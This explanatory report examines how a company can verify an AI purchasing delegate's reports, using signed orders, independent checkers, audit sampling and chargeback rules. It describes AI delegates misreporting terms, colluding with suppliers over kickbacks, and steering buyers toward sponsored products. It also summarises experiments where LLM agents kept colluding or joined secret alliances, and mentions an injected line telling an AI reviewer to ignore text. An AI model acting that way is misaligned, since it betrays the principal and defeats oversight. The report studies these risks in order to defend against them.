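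Sajja and Zimmermann used Gemini 3.6 Flash to turn their free-text contracts into structured terms, and a manual check found no errors. But these were finished contracts in which the parties had to state the main terms explicitly. In a long chat, the model would have to separate firm promises from offers that one side later withdrew, and from remarks such as "we usually take care of assembly". The AI judges in Advani's study did poorly at the related task of spotting false claims of success. Neither result shows how many promises a search would miss in an ordinary sales chat.

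The supplier's agent could also add text meant to manipulate the reviewer, such as a sentence telling any AI reading the transcript to ignore what follows. If the search is too cautious and reports ten possible promises for every purchase, the office manager will soon stop reading them.

### Talk that nobody recorded

Agents can also make promises by telephone, in a second chat or by email, and some delegates already make calls for their users. The supplier's salesperson might call the delegate to offer free assembly, which would leave no text to hash or search. A recording would help, but many places require consent from the people on the call. Without a recording, a dispute depends on each side's memory and any other evidence. Moffatt's account of a call was enough because Air Canada did not contradict it, but a supplier with its own notes would probably contradict the buyer's account.

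The company can limit the promises that bind it. Before the negotiation, it can tell the supplier that its delegate may commit the company only through a signed order and never to future purchases. A supplier given this notice can't easily argue that it reasonably believed otherwise. The company must then act consistently, because if it pays for an order its delegate agreed to by telephone, the supplier may reasonably expect it to do so again.

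The supplier can give the same notice about its own agent, and then a promise made in the chat to assemble the chairs for free is worth very little. If the company wants its chairs assembled, it should instruct the delegate not to sign until the order includes assembly.

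## When the counterparty and the delegate work together

The supplier's signature protects the company from its delegate only if the supplier has no reason to help the delegate mislead the company. The same condition applies to every record signed by a counterparty.

The assumption that the supplier and the delegate aren't working together usually holds for terms that cost the buyer money. The supplier wants to collect its 15% restocking fee and the $360 for the maintenance plan, so it has no reason to sign an order that leaves them out. The assumption is also fairly safe if the supplier and the delegate's operator have never dealt with each other and don't expect to again. It is weakest for the price, because the supplier profits from a high price and can share the extra with the operator.

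### A kickback of $2 a chair

Suppose the supplier would have sold the chairs for $78 each. The operator has its delegate agree to $85, and in return the supplier pays the operator $2 a chair.

| | At $78 | At $85 with the kickback |
|---|---|---|
| The company pays | $3,120 | $3,400 |
| The supplier keeps | $3,120 | $3,320 |
| The operator gets from the supplier | Nothing | $80 |

The company overpays by $280, of which the operator gets $80 and the supplier keeps $200. Any kickback between zero and $7 a chair would leave both the operator and the supplier better off. The $280 is the most the company could have saved, since an honest delegate might not have bargained all the way down to $78.

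Every check on the records succeeds. The delegate's report and the order both state $3,400, and both signatures are genuine. The record confirms that the report is accurate, but not that the price is good. The price isn't evidence of a bribe either, because a delegate that revealed the company's spending limit, like the one in the used-car sale that Li and Shi describe, could pay $85 without any kickback.

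A false record is a different kind of fraud. If the delegate and the supplier both signed a delivery note for 40 chairs when only 36 had arrived, the company would pay $340 for the missing four, but anyone could discover the fraud by counting the chairs. The $85-a-chair order contains no false statements, so to discover that fraud the company has to find out what other price was available or trace the payment to the operator.

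### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

Economists studied this kind of bargain long before AI agents existed. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; final version 1986) models a principal, a worker and a supervisor. The principal sees what the worker produces but not how hard the job was, so a worker with an easy job can put in less effort and blame the conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it, and the worker may pay to keep it hidden.

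In the chair purchase, the supplier is in the worker's position and the delegate is in the supervisor's. Suppose the delegate finds a signed quotation in which the supplier offered another customer the same chairs at $78. The supplier gains $280 if the company never sees the quotation, so it would pay the delegate up to $280 to hide it.

The principal can remove the temptation by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. The company would have to offer the operator $280 for the quotation. It would then spend $3,120 on chairs and $280 on the reward, and the $3,400 total is no better than being cheated. The company benefits only if it can lower the operator's usual fee. If such proof turned up in one purchase out of four, the rewards would average $70 a purchase, and the operator might accept a fee almost $70 lower. Tirole's supervisor dislikes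 uncertain income and would accept only a smaller reduction. The difference between the average reward and the fee reduction is part of the cost of preventing collusion.

Later versions of the model include the cost of paying a bribe. If disguising a bribe used up half of it, the operator would receive at most $140, so a reward of $140 would be enough.

The principal can also reduce what the worker gains from hiding the proof. If the company refused to pay more than $80 a chair, the supplier would gain only $2 a chair from secrecy. But then the company could not buy from honest suppliers whose chairs cost more than $80.

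Only some of the model's assumptions fit the chair purchase:

| Assumption | In the chair purchase |
|---|---|
| The supervisor can hide proof but not forge it | True of documents that outsiders sign, but the supplier can sign false ones to help the delegate |
| The supervisor and the worker can rely on their secret bargain | Plausible if the operator and the supplier deal with each other regularly |
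| The supervisor wants money | True of the operator, while the AI model responds to its training and instructions |
| The principal sets the pay of both | Rarely true, since the operator has standard fees and the supplier names its own price |
| The principal knows how much is at stake | False, because the company doesn't know about the $78 |

The most serious problem is that the company doesn't know about the $78, so it can't tell how large a bribe it would have to outbid. The delegate also has more power than Tirole's supervisor, because it negotiates the price as well as reporting it.

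The supplier could instead pay the operator not to look for proof at all, and then the delegate would never ask other suppliers for a price. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal needs no separate defence against it if looking takes little effort and is likely to turn something up. A software agent can request a quote with almost no effort, so the condition may hold here. The company must still make it worthwhile for the operator to hand over what the delegate finds.

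### One company on both sides

An operator that runs both the company's agent and the supplier's agent can work against the company without being bribed. It can see that the company will pay up to $85 and that the supplier will accept as little as $78, so it can settle on any price in between. If it earns a percentage of each sale, it will prefer $85. The two agents don't need to exchange any suspicious messages. The operator may also hold both signing keys, and AP2 lets one company play every role in a payment.

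It is less worrying for the delegate and the counterparty to share a model than to share an operator, because two unrelated operators can give the same model opposing instructions without seeing each other's. Claude acted for both buyers and sellers in Anthropic's Project Deal, but Anthropic had no stake in the prices.

A seller's platform can also supply the buyer's agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) reports Amazon's claim that its shopping assistant, Rufus, would add $10 billion to its sales in one year. It also considers an agent whose operator has a deal favouring the more expensive of two sellers. The user may not notice, because they still pay less than the maximum they set. The paper argues that if the operator's secret instructions override the user's, the software is legally the operator's agent and not the user's.

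The platform can influence the purchase before anyone discusses a price. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to study an assistant that asks mainly about features in which a favoured product excels. For example, the assistant might ask the company about back support but not about the warranty. The company answers truthfully, and a recommender that has no information about any sponsorship picks the favoured chair. Inspecting the final ranking would therefore reveal no paid boost.

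*TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) measured how much a travel agent's commission can affect sales. Simulated travellers considered the same trip twice, once after a sales message from a model that knew the commissions and once after a plain list of facts. In 143 borderline cases, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model playing the traveller and by 3.5 with another. The list had no sales language, so the difference reflects persuasive writing as well as the commission.

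The effect on real people may be larger. Yao Liu cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose from ebooks, a fifth of which were sponsored. They chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with an AI assistant and 22.4% with ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering.

### Experiments on collusion between agents

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether two agents keep colluding after the reason for it has gone. Each agent checked a short program for bugs, then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log, which was at least 2,000 characters. Each agent could send only two messages of 200 characters, so the rules required them to reject everything. But they earned points for judging the work correctly, and accepting usually earned them more. Cahyono counted an episode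 as collusive if both accepted.

Cahyono took 45 pairs that had started to collude, 15 for each of three models, and changed one condition at a time. When the agents learned that the points had stopped, both still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When one agent was replaced while the points continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs. Erasing both agents' memories after the points stopped ended the collusion, and so did letting the agents send complete logs.

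These agents broke a rule that they had no way to follow, and accepting a sensible summary is very different from taking a bribe. A smaller test with GPT-6-Luna is more relevant to false records. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". In 50 of 60 cases, agents from colluding pairs had accepted work without the log when they should have rejected it, but none of their 60 answers to the auditor was false.

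This is a little encouraging for a company that asks the supplier directly whether it paid the operator. But the test used only one model, the agent itself had nothing to lose by answering truthfully, and nobody had told the agents to keep a secret.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would join a secret alliance. In two games, they offered a model a private channel or private hints to share with one partner, and told it that this was unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer was worded neutrally, Claude accepted the private channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. A supplier's agent would probably choose neutral wording, such as "partner programme".

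One honest side can prevent an alliance, though. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer but often chose Claude as its partner, and Claude refused, so only 30% of GPT-4.1's private channels and 3% of its hint-sharing alliances went ahead. A delegate might also be more reluctant to form an alliance than a player in a game, who has no principal to betray.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two agents in a cooperating group a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to the rest of the group than without the channel. This is weak evidence of collusion, because chance alone would produce such a result for about half the models. When the researchers told the pair to pursue its own joint gain, the number rose to 15.

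None of these experiments had two agents sign a false record of a purchase, so they don't show how often that would happen. The operator is also a more obvious danger than the model, because an operator can instruct its delegate to favour the supplier that pays a commission.

### Quotes, carriers and banks

The most direct way to test the $85 price is to get a *rival quote*. If another supplier offers the same chairs for $80 on the same terms, the company knows it can save $200. The company should choose some of the suppliers itself and have them reply to its own address. Otherwise, a bribed delegate could ask only expensive suppliers or withhold the cheapest quote.

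The suppliers could also collude with each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers colluded significantly more when they could exchange messages, and that using different models for the sellers did not always reduce collusion. The company can ask for sealed quotes, but it can't stop the suppliers' agents from talking elsewhere.

A company without time to collect quotes can ask the delegate for a comparison. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that such a request, about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) long, removed the preference for sponsored products in all 12 models tested, except when the product was harmful. An operator could still defeat this by keeping cheaper suppliers out of the delegate's search results. A price comparison for one chair also doesn't reveal that the platform's questions led the company to the wrong chair.

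Carriers' records are more useful against false statements. The shipment's weight could show that the van carried 36 chairs, not 40, provided that the carrier weighed it and is independent of the supplier. But carriers don't check quality. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated online businesses, and all of them bought from some fraudulent suppliers. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money spent with those suppliers, and short shipments for the next largest share. A carrier's record might have exposed the short shipments but not the defects.

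The company's bank statement shows the $3,400 payment to the supplier but not the $80 that the supplier pays the operator. Even an auditor with access to the operator's accounts might miss the $80 if the supplier called it an advertising fee.

Figuera suggests comparing several witnesses in case a service signs a false receipt to help the operator. A real delivery should leave traces with the supplier, the carrier and the company's own staff, so a receipt that matches no other record is suspicious. The comparison requires at least one witness that is both honest and genuine. Parmalat's auditors, for example, accepted a bank confirmation that was forged. Comparing witnesses doesn't help against the kickback, because every honest witness would confirm the $85 price.

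### Rewards for reporting

The company could send the supplier its copy of the order and offer a $20 credit for any error the supplier finds. This would give an honest supplier a reason to look for the delegate's mistakes. A kickback leaves no error in the order, so the company would have to reward the supplier for revealing the kickback.

A reward offered only to the supplier would have to be close to the full $280. The supplier keeps $200, but the operator could give up part of its $80 to keep the supplier quiet. Offering the same reward to both and paying only the first to report costs less. Each would then keep quiet only if its share of the $280 were at least as large as the reward. With a reward of $150, they would need $300 between them, so at least one would do better by reporting. Competition authorities use the same idea when they offer to spare the first cartel member to confess.

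If the operator brings the supplier many customers, one customer's $150 reward is unlikely to make the supplier give up the $10,000 a year it would keep from 50 such orders. A large marketplace could offer more, or threaten to expel both the supplier and the operator. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so whoever offers them should ask for evidence, such as a signed message or a record of the payment.

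### Disclosing commissions

Many commissions are legal, and some operators announce that they earn them. To judge the $85 price, the company needs to know that this supplier pays a $2 commission on each chair and what the other suppliers would have paid. A general notice such as "we may earn a commission" doesn't include this information. Yao Liu points out that a "sponsored" label works in a list of ten options, where people can give the labelled one less weight, but has no obvious place in a single sentence of advice.

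The law may not require the operator to disclose its commission. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled on commissions that lenders paid car dealers for arranging loans. According to Gough Square Chambers' *Johnson v FirstRand*, the court held that liability for bribery requires a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty of loyalty, and that the dealers owed their customers no such duty. A platform that sells chairs and also supplies the buyer's agent resembles a dealer selling its own cars. The company would have a stronger claim against an operator it had hired only to buy for it.

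One customer did win on another ground. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling in Hopcraft v Wrench and Johnson v FirstRand Bank* (2025) reports that an undisclosed 55% commission made the lending relationship unfair under consumer credit law. That law wouldn't cover an ordinary chair order. Legal 500 describes arrangements that let brokers earn more by signing customers up at a higher interest rate. These closely resemble the $85 chair example, but the court did not specifically consider them.

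Even with full disclosure, the operator still has a reason to prefer the higher price. The company could instead require the operator to pass on every commission. The operator would then have to hand over the $80 and would gain nothing by accepting $85. It could still hide the payment, but that would break its contract. The operator would also have to charge the company for its work, so this option isn't available with a free shopping assistant funded by commissions.

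## How a principal would use the records

On 20 April, the delegate reports "$3,400, delivery 14 May, free returns". The supplier's signed order arrives the same day in a mailbox the delegate can't open. A careful reader would spot the differences between the report and the order, but the company makes many other purchases, and software can compare the two documents for every one.

This software, the *checker*, must be independent of the delegate. The company chooses the checker, which gets the order, the supplier's public key and the payment data without going through the delegate or its operator. It only compares fields, so it doesn't need a language model, which a supplier's text could manipulate. Ideally, the checker also holds the company's signing key. The delegate can then propose an order but can't sign one, and the company learns about a bad term while it can still refuse.

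### Comparing the report with the order

A program can't reliably compare the words "free returns" with the number 15. The delegate therefore has to fill in the same form as the order, with a restocking fee of 0%, and can add a sentence for people to read. The checker then takes four steps:

1. It verifies the supplier's signature on the order and the company's signature on the mandate.
2. It compares the report with the order, field by field.
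3. It compares the order with the mandate.
4. It matches the order to the company's payments, on the day and in later months.

| Term | Report | Signed order | Mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $3,400 | $3,400 | Up to $3,400 | Passes |
| Delivery | 14 May | 14 May | No limit set | Passes |
| Restocking fee | 0% | 15% | No limit set | The report is wrong |
| Maintenance plan | Missing | $30 a month for 12 months | Not covered | Missing from the report and outside the mandate |
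| 40 more chairs in autumn | Missing | Missing | Not covered | No alarm |

The second step has to run in both directions. A program that looked up only the fields in the report would find the wrong fee but miss the maintenance plan, which the report leaves out. The third step should use the full $3,760 that the order commits the company to pay, not just the total for the chairs.

The autumn order and the free assembly go unnoticed because no document mentions them. Someone would have to search the chat to find such promises.

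A term can also be present and still too vague to check. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply", which is machine-readable but doesn't settle whether a particular return is allowed. The paper rates each term as determinate, indeterminate or unknown, where "unknown" means the agent couldn't see the page. A checker could use the same ratings and not pass an order with an indeterminate fee.

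Vague terms seem to be common. An agent was given one shopping task at each of four large merchants, such as booking a hotel room within a fixed budget, and none of the merchants' pages made every term clear. One resort listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't mention tax, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay fit the budget. In a survey that applied fixed rules to 330 online shops, the full price could be determined at only 18. The agents stopped before checkout, where some shops would have shown more, and a single AI assistant rated the four merchant cases.

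Figuera suggests extending the comparison to everything the delegate does. Figuera concludes that if the delegate's log contains a request to a supplier with no matching receipt, either the delegate is lying or the supplier is colluding with it. But as long as few suppliers issue receipts, a missing one will usually have an innocent explanation.

### How many deals to check

The checker can examine every order at almost no cost. Reading a chat for side promises or calling a supplier takes a person's time, so the company might do these checks only for a random sample of orders.

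If 2% of reports are false, each check has a 98% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 100 checks all find nothing is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of finding at least one false report is about 87%. The same formula gives very different results for other rates:

| False reports | Chance that 100 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 3% | 95% |
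| 5% | 99% |

A hundred clean checks are therefore good evidence that the rate of false reports is below 3%, but they do little to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from zero. The calculation also assumes that checks detect every false report they cover. If they detect only half, a true rate of 2% produces the same results as a 1% rate would with perfect checks. At a 2% rate, a small company that makes 20 purchases a year has only a one-in-three chance of finding a false report that year, even if it checks every purchase.

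Checks can also deter false reports. Suppose the operator gains $50 from each undetected false report and loses $2,000 from each detected one. If the company checks a share *p* of its deals, the operator's average gain from a false report is 50 × (1 − *p*) − 2,000 × *p*. This is zero when *p* is 50/2,050, or about 2.4%, and at any higher rate the operator loses money on average. Deterring a false report worth $200 to the operator would take a rate of about 9%, so the company should check its larger deals more often. The delegate must not be able to predict which deals the company will check.

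The result depends heavily on the $2,000, and it isn't obvious who would pay it. The AI model has no money to lose. A developer could train the model against failed checks, but that might also teach it to make false statements that the checker misses. The operator would have to pay only if the contract required it, and a company that uses a free or cheap assistant is unlikely to get such a clause. Without one, the operator may lose only a customer. If that customer would have brought in $200 of future profit, the company has to check 20% of its deals to remove the gain. If the operator only has to give back the $50, the company has to check every deal.

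None of this applies to honest mistakes, since the operator doesn't gain from them. A penalty would still give the operator a reason to fix its software.

### Whether people check

Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005, and voters can use a separate app to check that the voting system received their vote correctly. Their reason for checking is similar to a chair buyer's, because their computer might display one choice and send another. In the 2013 municipal elections, when verification was first tested, voters verified 4,696 votes, or 3.43%, according to slides published by the Council of Europe. The organisers had expected 2%. The share was nearly 10% in the 2024 European election, the highest to date according to *I-voting* by RIA, the Estonian authority that runs the voting system.

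So more than nine in ten voters didn't check, even in an election. The few who do check may be enough to detect tampering across the country as a whole. If malicious software changed 100 votes at random and 10% of voters checked, the chance that nobody would notice would be less than one in 30,000. At the 2013 checking rate, that chance would be about 3%. These figures assume that the attacker can't tell who will check, and that voters who see a wrong vote report it rather than assume they made a mistake.

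If an operator gave every customer the same false report about returns, one alert customer could expose it. A company buying chairs benefits less from other customers' checks, because a mistake in its order harms only that company, which will find it only by looking. The checker should therefore run automatically and involve a person only when it finds a discrepancy.

### What the Bybit signers saw

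People who review a transaction can still approve the wrong one. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency in a wallet that required at least three people to approve each transaction. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

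Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how it worked. The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus group, had got into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose web page Bybit used to approve transactions. They added a few lines of code to the page, which behaved normally for everyone else. When a Bybit signer was about to sign, the code did the following:

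1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It replaced the details with the attackers' own.
3. It sent the altered transaction to the signer's wallet for a signature.
4. It put the real transaction back on the page and kept the signature for the altered one.

The altered transaction changed which program controlled the wallet, and the new program let the attackers take everything.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed all the signers the transfer they expected. The signers' own wallets may have shown the altered transfer, but as long strings of characters that are easy to confuse with those of the expected one. Some hardware wallets can't display this kind of message, so their users sign without seeing what it says. Requiring three signers didn't help, because all three relied on the same page.

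The same could happen with the chairs if an approval screen showed free returns but the software gave the company an order to sign that included the 15% return fee. The theft suggests that the company needs a display that runs on a device or service the delegate and its operator can't change, and that builds what it shows from the exact data the company will sign. The display should also state the terms in words, such as "You pay $127.50 if you return ten chairs". Rivas and colleagues recommend a similar simplification for Bybit, which mostly needed plain transfers and could have used a wallet that allowed little else.

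Software could have caught the theft too. The signature didn't match the transaction shown on the page, and Safe{Wallet} has since added a check for this. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed rules before it goes ahead, much like a checker that compares an order with a mandate.

Consumer products are starting to include approval screens. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for some of its American subscribers. The user approves each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID, and the approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details on the screen. If any of these change, the user must approve the purchase again. The details don't include a restocking fee, and the company that runs the shopping agent also provides the screen.

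### Meridian Crossing buys 100 tents

The MACH Alliance, an industry group for business software, has built a prototype that includes most of the parts described so far. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) tells the story of Meridian Crossing, an invented retailer that needs 100 tents. Its agent may pay up to $94 each and must keep that limit secret. Four suppliers advertise in a directory:

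| Supplier | Lowest price it will accept | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | $86 | Concedes steadily |
| Cascade | $89 | Opens lower than Summit and drops faster |
| Alpine | $95 | Barely moves |
| RidgeLine | Advertises the best prices | Has credentials that fail the checks |

The buyer's agent first checks that each supplier has a real cryptographic key, that a trusted issuer signed the supplier's credentials, and that the supplier's agent is authorized to make commitments for the company. The buyer's agent never contacts RidgeLine. It also calls only web addresses on an approved list, because a listing with a valid signature can still contain an unsafe link.

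The agent then bargains with the other three suppliers at once. It uses rival quotes to decide how hard to press each supplier, but doesn't tell one what another has offered. It accepts nothing until all three have given a final answer, because otherwise the order would go to whoever replied first. In the standard run, Cascade's final price is $91.68 and Summit's is $92.24, so Cascade wins with a total of $9,168.

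Each company keeps a signed, hash-chained record of its own half of every conversation, and there is no shared database. Together, the two halves prove the deal because the offer and the acceptance contain identical terms. The software also writes a record when a negotiation ends without a deal. A real buyer would also want to keep the supplier's signed messages, since the supplier may not hand over its half in a dispute.

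Payment is a separate step, and a person must approve it if the amount is above $9,100. The designers chose this figure so that the standard run always stops for approval. When AI models did the bargaining, prices varied, and between 53% and 64% of runs stopped for approval while the rest paid automatically. In MACH Alliance's sequence, this approval comes after the buyer has committed to the deal, so a person who refused to pay might put the company in breach of contract. The chair buyer should therefore require approval before signing.

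In earlier runs, where no supplier competed hard, the buyer's agent paid $91.88 on average and the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs. Every message had a valid signature, every price was within the mandate, and the audit trail was complete, so in MACH Alliance's words, "nothing looks wrong". The agent had no rival offer to use as leverage, which the team discovered only by running the same negotiation many times. Even in the later standard run, the price was $5.68 per tent above the lowest price Summit would have accepted, or $568 for 100 tents.

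A person asked to approve the $9,168 payment would see the same clean record. Rival quotes would help more, as would comparing many deals. The chair company can't repeat a real purchase 20 times, but it can calculate from its records what share of the limit the delegate spent on each order. A delegate that nearly always spends the whole limit may be revealing the limit to sellers.

The prototype provides only limited evidence, because one team built both sides, nobody tried to falsify a record, and the negotiation format was a draft marked as unfit for production. The team also had trouble keeping the limit secret, because models write numbers in unexpected ways. One private figure leaked as "9.168k".

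### Refunds, chargebacks and court

The chairs arrive on 14 May, and in June the company returns ten of them. Those ten cost $850, so the 15% fee is $127.50, but the supplier deducts 25%, or $212.50. The company wants the $85 difference back. The easiest way to use the record is to email the supplier its own signed order and ask for the money. Neither side would go to court over $85, so the order is most useful if it settles the dispute at this stage.

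If the argument continues, each kind of evidence can prove something different. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues use a grading scheme called RAILS, which would apply to the chairs roughly like this:

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The delegate's own log | What the delegate claims to have seen |
| The order signed by the supplier | That the supplier committed to a 15% fee |
| A copy of the web page saved by an independent witness | That the page displayed "free returns" at a certain time |
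| The card processor's record | The amount, the seller, the time and the status of the payment |
| The carrier's scan | That a delivery took place, and when |

None of the four merchants in the pilot offered signed terms before the purchase, so the agent had only the first kind of evidence when it had to decide.

A buyer who paid by card can also ask the card issuer to reverse the payment (a *chargeback*), but "My agent wasn't allowed to buy this" is a weak claim under American consumer rules. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that a bank transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the means to pay, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. For commercial payment orders and wires, the bank can generally hold its customer to a payment if the bank followed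 the agreed security procedure in good faith.

Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. The rules contain no special procedure for disputes about agents. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express, by contrast, has committed to cover its customers for erroneous purchases by registered agents. A mandate and a signed order would be natural evidence of such an error.

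A principal has a stronger claim when arguing that the seller didn't deliver what it agreed to. Goodwin notes that American credit card law lets consumers dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss. The signed order shows what the seller agreed to. The documents in Google's payment protocol can serve the same purpose if they contain the disputed term.

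The company should keep its own copies of the records for as long as anyone could make a claim. Visa's new rules require an order confirmation to stay available for at least 120 days after the payment. For a payment on 20 April, the required period ends on 18 August, which covers the dispute over returns in June. But the maintenance charges continue until the following spring, and the supplier might ask about the autumn order in September.

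The dispute over the $360 maintenance plan is different. If the company's key signed the order, the supplier has good evidence for the plan, and the company's complaint is against the operator. Chargeflow finds no card-network rule that makes an agent's operator liable, and OpenAI's wallet terms say OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. According to Goodwin, the law on disputes between users and these platforms is unsettled. The outcome depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

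For this claim, the company needs three documents: its instructions, the signed order and the delegate's report. The report is easy to overlook, but it is the only evidence that the delegate told the company returns were free and did not mention the plan. The company should save it outside the operator's system with a trusted timestamp. Visa requires registered agent providers to preserve records of each transaction, but the provider would be the company's opponent in this dispute.

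The supplier may also question whether the company authorised its agent's promises. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies the reasoning of the Air Canada case to a customer's agent and points out that businesses currently collect no evidence of such authorisation, in either direction. A mandate that the supplier received before the deal would help both sides by showing that the company had approved the chairs but not an order for autumn.

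Whoever offers a digital record in court usually has to show that it is what it appears to be. American federal courts accept a written certificate from a qualified person that a copy has the same hash as the original, so that person often doesn't need to testify. The judge still decides what the terms mean, and a good record can hurt the company that kept it. If the mandate had allowed "chairs and related services", the company would struggle to argue that the maintenance plan was outside it.

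### Why sellers might sign, and who would pay

Figuera names three possible reasons for sellers to issue receipts. A regulator could require receipts, payment systems could pay only sellers that issue them, or buyers could come to prefer such sellers and pay them more. The European Union's AI Act already requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but an agent that buys chairs probably isn't one, and the Act doesn't require the seller to sign anything.

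Chargebacks may give sellers a more immediate reason to sign these records. A shop normally disputes a chargeback with evidence that a person browsed the site, filled a basket and clicked "buy". Chargeflow points out that this evidence is missing or misleading when an agent places the order, because the device and network address belong to the agent's platform. A mandate from the buyer and terms signed by both sides could replace that evidence. Sellers with many chargebacks also risk penalties from their payment processors.

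Receipts can also help a seller's reputation. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* suggests attaching them to reviews as proof of purchase. But a seller could buy from itself to get receipts for fake reviews, so a receipt doesn't prove that the reviewer is independent of the seller.

Some sellers have reasons not to sign. A signed order makes it harder for them to deny a promise, correct a pricing mistake or charge an extra fee. Being vague about the full price can also be profitable. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite field experiments in which shoppers bought more items, and more expensive ones, when fees appeared late. An agent with a firm budget could leave if it can't work out the full price, which would make vagueness less attractive to sellers as more people buy through agents. The experiments don't show that the shops in the survey were vague on purpose.

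Figuera's tests showed that the computing costs are small. Changing an old ordering system to sign receipts is likely to cost far more, and sellers would presumably recover that through their prices. A marketplace could do the work once for many small suppliers, although it would then hold their signing keys.

The buyer pays for checking. If 2% of reports are false and each false report costs the company $50, the average loss is $1 per deal. A ten-minute manual check costs $5 at $30 an hour, so checking every deal would cost more than it saves. Checking a random 5% of deals costs an average of 25 cents per deal. For the chairs, where the hidden terms could cost up to $870, a ten-minute check is clearly worthwhile. An operator could offer to include checking in its fee, but then it would be choosing its own auditor.

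To avoid later disputes, *TessPay* (2026) proposes locking the buyer's payment under terms the user has approved and releasing it only when there is cryptographic proof that the seller did the work. This suits digital tasks better than furniture, because software can't prove that 40 chairs arrived undamaged. The supplier would also wait longer for its money and might raise the price to cover that. The system would have released the $3,400 by June, so it wouldn't help with the restocking fee.

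### What the records reveal about the buyer

A file of the company's mandates, orders and payments shows what the company buys, from whom, how much it is willing to pay and what its delegate can do without approval. A supplier that saw a mandate with a price limit of $85 would have little reason to offer $78. The company should therefore give the supplier only the part of the mandate that authorizes the delegate to buy chairs, and keep the price limit with the checker.

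Publishing the hash of an order can reveal the order's details. If the company publishes a hash to fix the order's date, a competitor can't reverse it, but it can hash its own guesses and look for a match. Suppose the competitor knows every detail except the price, which it expects to be between $70 and $100. There are only 3,001 possible prices in whole cents, and a laptop can hash the order with each of them in well under a second. Including a long random number in the order prevents this.

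Some payment records are public by design. Anyone who sees an x402 receipt can look up the buyer's wallet address on the blockchain and find the wallet's other payments. A company can reveal less by using many wallets, but it then has more accounts to match against its records.

Figuera mentions techniques that would let a principal search a log of encrypted receipts without revealing what it is looking for, though they require significant computation. Figuera also suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as for the principal. The regulator could then audit the company without its help, but could also read what the company's agents do at any time.

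An outside checker would see more than any supplier, because it needs the mandate, the report, the order and the payments together. The company can limit this by running the checker on its own computers. In a dispute, the company can hand over only what the claim requires. To recover the $85, it needs to show the signed order and the record of the refund, but not the price limit or the chat with other suppliers. If a signature covers the whole order, the company normally has to reveal every field to anyone who wants to check the signature. Formats that hash each field separately and sign the list of hashes would let the company reveal the restocking fee and keep the unit price private.
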